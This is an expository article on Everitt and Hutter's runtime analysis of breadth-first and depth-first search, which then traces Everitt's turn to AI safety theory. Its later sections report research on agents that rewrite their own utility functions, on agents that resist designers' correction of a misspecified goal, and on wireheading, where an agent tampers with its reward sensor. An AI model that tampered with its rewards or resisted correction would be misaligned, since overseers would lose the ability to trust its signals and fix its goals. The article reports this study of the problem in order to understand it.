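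Let Y be the position of the first goal on level g, counting from the left. Finding it is like repeating a trial that succeeds with probability p, so Y averages about 1/p if the level has many more than 1/p nodes. BFS explores all 2^g − 1 nodes above level g and then Y nodes on it:

average BFS runtime ≈ 2^g − 1 + 1/p.

DFS passes Y − 1 nodes on level g that are not goals, and it explores everything below each of them before moving on. One such node and its descendants make up 2^(D−g+1) − 1 nodes. With the goal itself and the nodes above level g, the total comes to roughly (Y − 1) · 2^(D−g+1) + 2, so

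average DFS runtime ≈ (1/p − 1) · 2^(D−g+1) + 2.

The final 2 is an underestimate because DFS has to explore g nodes just to reach level g. This matters only when the search is very short.

To find the crossover, note that BFS takes between 2^g and 2^(g+1) nodes whenever there is a goal. Setting each of these equal to the DFS formula without its final 2, and taking logarithms, gives a narrow band. BFS is faster on average when

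g < D/2 + log₂((1 − p)/p)/2,

and DFS is faster when g exceeds the right-hand side by more than 1/2. For a tree with b branches at each node, the logarithm has base b instead of 2.

With D = 14 and p = 0.1, the logarithmic term is about 1.6, so the crossover lies between 8.6 and 9.1. On level 9, the formulas give 521 nodes for BFS and 578 for DFS. On level 10, they give 1,033 for BFS and 290 for DFS.

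Everitt and Hutter tested the formulas on 1,000 randomly generated trees per setting, leaving out trees without a goal. These are some of the measured averages for D = 14:

| Goal level | p = 0.1: BFS | p = 0.1: DFS | p = 0.01: BFS | p = 0.01: DFS | p = 0.001: BFS | p = 0.001: DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 | 1,104 | 332 | 9,832 | 369 | 14,530 |
| 11 | 2,056 | 152 | 2,143 | 1,534 | 2,747 | 11,200 |
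| 14 | 16,390 | 30 | 16,480 | 208 | 17,360 | 1,971 |

The BFS predictions were within 3 per cent of the measured averages. The DFS predictions were within 8 per cent, except for the shortest search, where the formula gives 20 nodes and the average was 30. Korf's worst-case formula is much further off. It gives 2^(g+2) nodes for iterative deepening, which is 1,024 on level 8, whereas doubling the BFS average for p = 0.1 gives 528.

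BFS performs better relative to DFS when goals are rarer. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the first goal is about 90 positions further along its level. Each extra position adds one node for BFS but about 16 for DFS on level 11, because DFS also explores everything below. The DFS average therefore rises tenfold while the BFS average barely changes, and at p = 0.001 BFS becomes faster on that level. As a rule of thumb, the crossover moves one level deeper each time p falls by a factor of four. At p = 1/2 it is near the middle of the tree.

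### A single goal, and a known level

If level g has exactly one goal, at a random position, then Y averages about half the width of the level. On average, BFS explores about 1.5 · 2^g nodes and DFS about 2^D, which is half the tree, so BFS is faster unless the goal is on the bottom level.

*BFS versus DFS for fixed-level targets in ordered trees* (2024) gives exact average search times for a single target. The averages are over all ordered trees with n edges, in which a node may have any number of children, and over all nodes on a chosen level. For large n, BFS is faster if and only if that level is at most about 0.789√n. With 10,000 edges the threshold is level 79, slightly below the average node level of about 89. In a complete binary tree the average level is close to D − 1, so there too DFS becomes faster near the average level. Whether the same holds for random binary trees is an open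 question.

In these ordered trees, DFS explores about half the nodes on average, almost regardless of the target's level. BFS explores a negligible share of the tree when the target is close enough to the root. When the target is well below the typical level, BFS explores nearly the whole tree and takes about twice as long as DFS.

A searcher who knows the goal level can beat both methods by stopping DFS at that level. *BFS versus DFS for fixed-level targets in ordered trees* proves that this truncated search takes half as long as BFS for a single target on a level proportional to √n. The saving can be far larger in Everitt and Hutter's model. With p = 0.1 and goals on level 8, DFS with a depth limit of 8 visits about 25 nodes on average, compared with 264 for BFS and 1,104 for DFS with a limit of 14.

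This makes the crossover formula less useful in practice, since anyone who knows g exactly should use neither of the methods it compares. The objection doesn't apply when g is known only roughly, because a depth limit set too shallow would make DFS miss the goals. A more realistic model, with goals on several levels, also builds on the single-level formulas.

### Goals on several levels

In the extended model, each level k has its own goal probability, p_k. BFS finishes one level before starting the next, so its average runtime follows from the single-level result and the probability that each level is the first to contain a goal.

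DFS moves between levels and could find a goal on any of them. For each level separately, Everitt and Hutter approximated the time until DFS finds a goal there by an exponential random variable, which describes the wait for an event that occurs at a constant rate. For level k, the rate is −ln(1 − p_k) / 2^(D−k+1). DFS stops at the earliest of these times. The minimum of independent exponential variables is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of their rates, so the average DFS runtime, given that a goal exists, is about 1 divided by that sum.

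Suppose D = 14 and the goal probability is 0.01 on levels 11 and 14 and zero elsewhere. Level 14 alone would give an average of about 199 nodes, and level 11 alone about 1,592. Together they give about 177.

A short program can compare the two estimates for this model, which has no simple formula for the point where one search becomes faster than the other. Everitt and Hutter made this comparison on trees where the goal probability peaks at one level and falls off above and below it. They concluded that a wider spread favours BFS, partly because it lowers the probability at the peak and partly because goals appear closer to the root.

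Their measurements support this when the peak is deep. With a peak on level 11, DFS explored 97 nodes and BFS 2,048 at the narrowest spread, compared with 210 and 249 at the widest. The pattern is less simple with a peak on level 8, where BFS was 2.6 times as fast as DFS at the narrowest spread, 7.2 times as fast at the next, and only 1.2 times as fast at the widest. A very wide spread seems to make the two methods similar in speed wherever the peak is.

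### From trees to graphs

In a graph, several paths can lead to the same node, so subtree sizes no longer determine the runtime. Everitt and Hutter replaced them with a length-to-depth counter, L(n, d), the expected number of nodes at depth d that DFS can still reach after travelling n steps. Depth means the shortest distance from the start, which may be less than the number of steps travelled. Summing L(n, d) over all depths gives S(n), the expected number of nodes still within reach.

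After n + 1 steps, DFS explores everything it can reach from there before it backs up and tries the other branches from step n. If the first goal is in those branches, the runtime is between S(n + 1) and S(n). Weighting these values by the probability of finding the first goal at each stage gives lower and upper bounds on the average runtime, and their midpoint serves as an estimate.

The bounds are less informative when S(n) shrinks quickly. In a complete tree with b branches at each node, S(n) is about b times S(n + 1), so the bounds are about a factor of b apart. Everitt and Hutter warned that they may be almost useless for such trees, which need the separate tree formulas. The average search time of BFS is simpler to predict because it depends only on the goal probabilities and the number of nodes at each depth.

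They worked out the counter exactly for two problems about building strings. In the simpler one, the binary grammar, the search starts from an empty string and each step inserts an *a* or a *b* anywhere. There are 2^d strings of length d, the same as the number of nodes on level d of a binary tree, so BFS takes the same time on the grammar as on the tree. But a string can have several parents. For example, *bbaaab* can come from *baaab*, *bbaab* or *bbaaa*.

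If DFS always inserts an *a* first, then after n steps it has a string of n *a*'s, and it can still reach every longer string with at least n *a*'s. After nine steps, that includes 67 strings of length 11 and 3,473 of length 14, about 52 times as many. A binary tree has only eight times as many nodes on level 14 as on level 11. DFS therefore spends much longer at the bottom of the grammar's graph before it covers much of level 11. With D = 14, p = 0.1 and goals on level 11, it explored 1,815 nodes on average, compared with 152 in the tree. BFS explored 2,058, so DFS was only slightly faster.

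The second application was the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Everitt and Hutter estimated the counter from a sample. They ran BFS to depth 9 and counted how many neighbours of a typical position were closer to the start and how many were further from it. They estimated the goal's depth from the Manhattan distance, which is the total number of rows and columns that the tiles are from their places. The actual distance averaged about 1.5 times this figure.

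Everitt and Hutter used a version of DFS that does not remember visited positions, with a depth limit of 20. A version that remembered them repeatedly missed large parts of the puzzle, because first reaching a position by a long path could prevent it from later taking a shorter path through that position. The average DFS runtimes mostly fell between the predicted bounds. BFS was almost always faster, as expected with a single goal. To make the problem more favourable to DFS, they also placed artificial goals in the puzzle's graph. BFS was faster when these goals centred on depths 1 to 9, and DFS was faster from depth 10 onwards.

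### How often the prediction is right

Everitt and Hutter also checked how often the boundary correctly predicted the faster method on individual problems. It was right for 79 per cent of trees with one goal level, 74 per cent of trees with several, and 87 per cent of binary grammar problems. Each figure comes from about 100 problems, so the difference between 79 and 74 per cent could easily be due to chance. In the 8-puzzle graph with artificial goals on one level, the boundary was right 90 per cent of the time.

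They describe their predictions as more accurate than these figures show. They call the boundary for one goal level almost perfect, with failures only very close to the line, although the boundary was wrong about one time in five. They say the midpoint estimate for the binary grammar has an error within 30 per cent, but in one setting the estimate was 165 nodes and the measured average was 122, an error of 35 per cent.

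Some wrong predictions are unavoidable, because the boundary is based on average runtimes and the method that is slower on average can still be faster on a particular tree. With D = 14, p = 0.1 and goals on level 8, DFS takes about four times as long as BFS on average, but it is faster whenever one of the first two nodes on level 8 is a goal, which happens in 19 per cent of trees. Even a perfect formula for the averages would pick the wrong method for those trees. For someone who has to solve many similar problems, the accuracy of the runtime estimates matters more than how often the faster method is predicted correctly.

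### Limits and later use

The main obstacle to using the formulas is that they require the goal probabilities. Everitt and Hutter called estimating these a major open question. They suggested solving some instances of a problem, recording what fraction of the nodes explored on each level were goals, and training a statistical model to predict these fractions for new instances. For the 8-puzzle, their estimated goal distribution only roughly matched the true one, and the runtime predictions were inaccurate where the two differed.

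The formulas also assume that nodes on a level are goals independently of one another. But changing one detail of a solution often gives another solution, so goals may cluster. Suppose one node in ten on level 11 is still a goal, but the goals come in adjacent groups of ten. The first goal is then roughly ten times as far along the level. The average DFS runtime rises from about 150 nodes to roughly 1,500, while BFS needs fewer than 100 extra nodes. A searcher who knew p but not about the clusters would therefore underestimate the DFS runtime about tenfold.

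Neither breadth-first nor depth-first search uses a heuristic, an estimate of how close a node is to a goal, though many practical search programs do. Everitt and Hutter only sketched an extension to heuristic search. They suggested modeling a good heuristic as either moving the goals closer to the start or reducing the number of branches, and left the question of which works better to experiments.

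Search without guidance still matters in heuristic search, because a heuristic can stop being informative in part of the search space. Platnick, Tomasz and colleagues (2025), in *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions*, compared BFS with random walks as ways out of such a region. The walks have a fixed length and restart from the same point until one finds an exit.

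They assumed a fixed number of goals at random positions on one level, instead of giving each node an independent chance of being a goal. This makes little difference for BFS. With 26 goals among the 256 nodes on level 8 of a binary tree, their formula gives an average of 264.5 nodes searched, and Everitt and Hutter's gives 265 for p = 0.1. Rare goals again favour BFS, because every failed random walk wastes all its steps. In a tree with four branches at each node and goals six steps away, about 18 goals among the 4,096 nodes on that level are enough to make six-step random walks at least as fast as BFS on average.

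Neither method was better on all the planning benchmarks. In domains where an exit was always within a fixed distance, the BFS version was faster, or the only one to succeed, on 56.3 per cent of problems. In domains without such a limit, a random-walk version with varying walk lengths did better on 70.3 per cent of the problems in the harder of two test sets. Platnick and colleagues cite the 2015 analysis of tree search as related work, but leave to future research whether its models of goal locations apply to these regions.

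## From search to universal AI and safety

Everitt's work on search overlapped with his first work on AI safety. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, by Everitt, Leike and Hutter, is about agents that are part of the world they act on. It dates from June 2015, the same year Everitt and Hutter published their papers on breadth-first and depth-first search. They released an extended version of the search papers in April 2018. By then safety was Everitt's main subject, and his PhD thesis at the Australian National University is titled *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*.

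The best evidence of how Everitt came to AI safety is in his papers' acknowledgements. The 2015 decision theory paper started at a Canberra workshop sponsored by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also credits a workshop in this series. One participant was Samuel Rathmanner, Hutter's co-author on universal induction. The 2016 paper cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the danger of losing control of very capable AI, to explain why the subject matters.

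These papers do not present the search research as a step towards safety, and the decision theory paper doesn't cite it. Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a biography from his PhD years, lists papers on both subjects together and gives no reason for the move. The idea that his search research led to his safety work is an inference from dates, colleagues and shared ideas, most importantly AIXI.

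### AIXI as an ideal searcher

AIXI is Hutter's model of an agent that knows almost nothing about its environment but has unlimited computing power. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It considers every environment that a program could simulate and gives an environment of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^(−K). This is the idea behind the universal distribution m, applied to environments that respond to actions instead of to fixed functions. Write ξ for the resulting weighted average of all the environments' predictions. With two steps left, AIXI chooses the action a₁ that maximises

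Σ over e₁ of [ max over a₂ of Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂) ].

The formula alternates between averaging over what the environment might do and maximising over what the agent can do, which is why this kind of planning is called expectimax. The more steps remain, the longer the alternation continues.

The agent explores as a result of its planning, without a special rule for exploration. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.5. A second button has a 0.4 probability of always giving 1, and otherwise always gives 0. With one press left, the first button is better, with an expected reward of 0.5 against 0.4. With two presses left, trying the second button first has an expected reward of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, because the agent can switch to the first button if the second gives nothing. Pressing the first button twice gives a total of 1.

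An optimiser under m faces the same choice between a point that looks good and a point that would give it more information. Finding a needle is a special case of AIXI's problem, in which each action is a probe and the reward is 0 until the agent finds the needle and 1 at every step from then on. An agent that lives for n steps and finds the needle on probe T collects a total reward of n − T + 1. If n is at least the size of the search space, maximising expected reward is the same as minimising average optimisation time.

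Neither AIXI nor the universal optimiser is computable. Heinisch notes in *Universal agents and utility functions* that AIXI needs infinite computing power and a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Everitt and colleagues cited Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI in the free-lunch paper, so they knew of the parallel when they wrote it.

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence. An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards across all computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K). Hibbard showed how to rig this measure through the choice of reference machine. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that AIXI is the most intelligent agent under this definition.

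In *A Topological Approach to Meta-heuristics*, the extended search paper, Everitt and Hutter (2018) remark, citing Legg and Hutter, that one can "equate intelligence with (Bayesian expectimax) optimisation performance". They use this to argue that even small improvements in search could benefit many parts of AI. The paper's stated long-term aim is a search program that adapts its strategy to the problem. About a month later, Everitt, Lea and Hutter used the same Legg–Hutter definition to warn that when agents have conflicting goals, the more intelligent ones can be expected to win control, which makes better optimisation a possible danger as well as a benefit.

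### Agents that can change themselves and their rewards

In the free-lunch papers, an optimiser cannot change the function it searches, its own search rule or the values it observes. AIXI can change its environment, but in the model the agent itself is still separate from that environment. A real machine runs on hardware that its own actions might affect. Everitt's 2015 and 2016 papers add this possibility in stages.

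In the decision theory paper, Everitt, Leike and Hutter studied how an agent should plan over many steps when its own actions are evidence about the world. In the one-step model, a hidden state s influences both the agent's action a and the percept e. Evidential decision theory conditions the probability of s on the action, using P(s | a). Causal decision theory treats the action as an intervention from outside and keeps P(s). They represented this intervention with Judea Pearl's do-operator, which deletes the arrows into the action in a causal graph.

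The two theories disagree in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that always contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an evidential agent values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. A causal agent that starts with even odds on the contents computes $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, so it takes both. The theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, since the evidential agent takes one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

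Evidential decision theory can be extended to several steps in two ways. The agent can update on its next action alone, or on its whole plan for the future. In one of the paper's examples, a parasite makes people want to stroke cats, and an agent can pay a doctor to test for and remove it. An agent that updates on its whole plan reasons that it would refuse to stroke a kitten, takes this as a sign of health and skips the doctor. An agent that updates only on its next action pays for the test. Causal decision theory has only one extension, because intervening gives the agent no evidence about the hidden state, however many future interventions it considers.

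Everitt and colleagues judged the theories by how much utility they obtain, and none did best on every problem. The evidential agents did better in the Newcomb problems, and the causal agent did better in the parasite problems. The causal agent's choices also depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. Merging all the hidden states into one leaves every observable probability unchanged but makes the causal agent act like the evidential agent that updates on its next action. Everitt and colleagues knew of no general principle for this division, and called finding a satisfactory theory an important open problem.

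The self-modification paper examines whether an agent would want to rewrite its own goals. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that it would not, since a future self with other goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. In the paper's model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and its choice of the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function gives each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up these scores with a discount factor γ for later steps.

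The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

| Agent | Scores the future by | Assumes future actions follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | either policy | rewrites its goals |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it will actually have | makes only harmless changes |

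The hedonistic agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. This gives the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. A hedonistic chess program that found a way to make this change would no longer play to win. The realistic agent would foresee that it would play badly after the change, and would count this as a loss by its current utility function. The proof for the realistic agent repeats this argument at each step. If a new policy did worse by the original utility function, switching to it would have a lower value than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not switch.

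Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had proved that an agent would not change its utility function, but assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that every optimal policy is safe in this sense, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily.

Safety here means only that the agent keeps pursuing its original utility function. If the designers specified that function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, since exploration usually lowers the reward it expects. The theorem also assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows what each modification will do. Any agent that people could build would have bounded rationality, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*,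 proved that the result fails for such agents, whose performance may deteriorate exponentially when they can modify themselves.

A realistic chess agent might also leave its goals alone and tamper with the reward it receives. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) addresses this problem, known as wireheading. In the paper's model, an evaluator sends the agent a reward equal to the utility of the world's state, using a utility function the agent doesn't know. The agent sees only its sensor's reading of the reward, which it may have corrupted. It aims to learn the true utility function from these readings and then maximise it.

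Learning a utility function does not by itself remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its sensor. Suppose a chess agent can reach either a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, it will conclude from the reading that losing is worth 1. The agent therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.

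Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if two predictions of the reward agree in every state that the action might lead to. The first, B, is the agent's forecast of the sensor reading. The second, C, is the reward implied by the agent's beliefs about the true utility function. For the rigged loss, B gives a reading of 1 a probability of 1, while C gives it 1/3, so the action is ruled out. An honest loss is allowed but has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

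Under the constraint, the agent's expected belief about the utility function after seeing the reward equals its belief beforehand. It can still learn from the reward, but it cannot plan to be persuaded of something convenient. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: seeing milk there is informative, but the decision to look should not be. They prove that the value of an allowed action a reduces to

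V(a) = Σ over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where u ranges over the possible utility functions. The sensor reading no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by corrupting it.

They also tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum reading of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. But this agent first had to work out C from two states known to be free of tampering, and a designer may not be able to identify such states in a complex system. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it rules out an incentive to tamper but not accidental tampering.

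### What carried over

Although AIXI links these papers to the universal distribution, their main theorems don't depend on that distribution, because they hold for a wide range of beliefs about the environment. The wireheading test does favor simpler utility functions. It ranks ten of them roughly by simplicity and gives the kth a prior weight proportional to 1/k. Everitt and Hutter left open whether Solomonoff-style priors for B and C could agree closely enough for their result to hold.

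Everitt and his co-authors use the same approach in the free-lunch paper and the three safety papers. They specify what an ideal agent maximises, average over what it does not know, and prove what its best choice would be, ignoring how much computation this would take. The counting arguments and the linear lower bounds on optimisation time have no counterpart in the safety papers. Everitt also does not seem to have continued the runtime analysis of breadth-first and depth-first search after the 2018 version. That analysis was about how long a search takes, whereas the safety papers assume that the agent has already found the best policy.

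Everitt continued to use the causal graphs of the 2015 decision theory paper in his later work on AI safety. Everitt and Hutter (2018) used them to classify the ways a reward-driven agent can come to have the wrong goals, in a report that lists Everitt's affiliation as both DeepMind and the Australian National University. According to dblp's publication list, *Tom Everitt*, the two returned to reward tampering in a 2019 preprint and published a journal version with two more co-authors in 2021. This work uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark an agent's decisions and goals. In an abstract for a 2022 talk, published by UCL ELLIS (2022), Everitt proposed Pearl's theory of causality as a formal framework for reasoning about AI risk, with causal definitions of incentives, agents and side effects. By June 2025 he was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, leading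 a group on causal incentives. Everitt (2025) wrote that month that an agent needs a causal model of the world to be robust, but needs less causal knowledge to generalise to new tasks.
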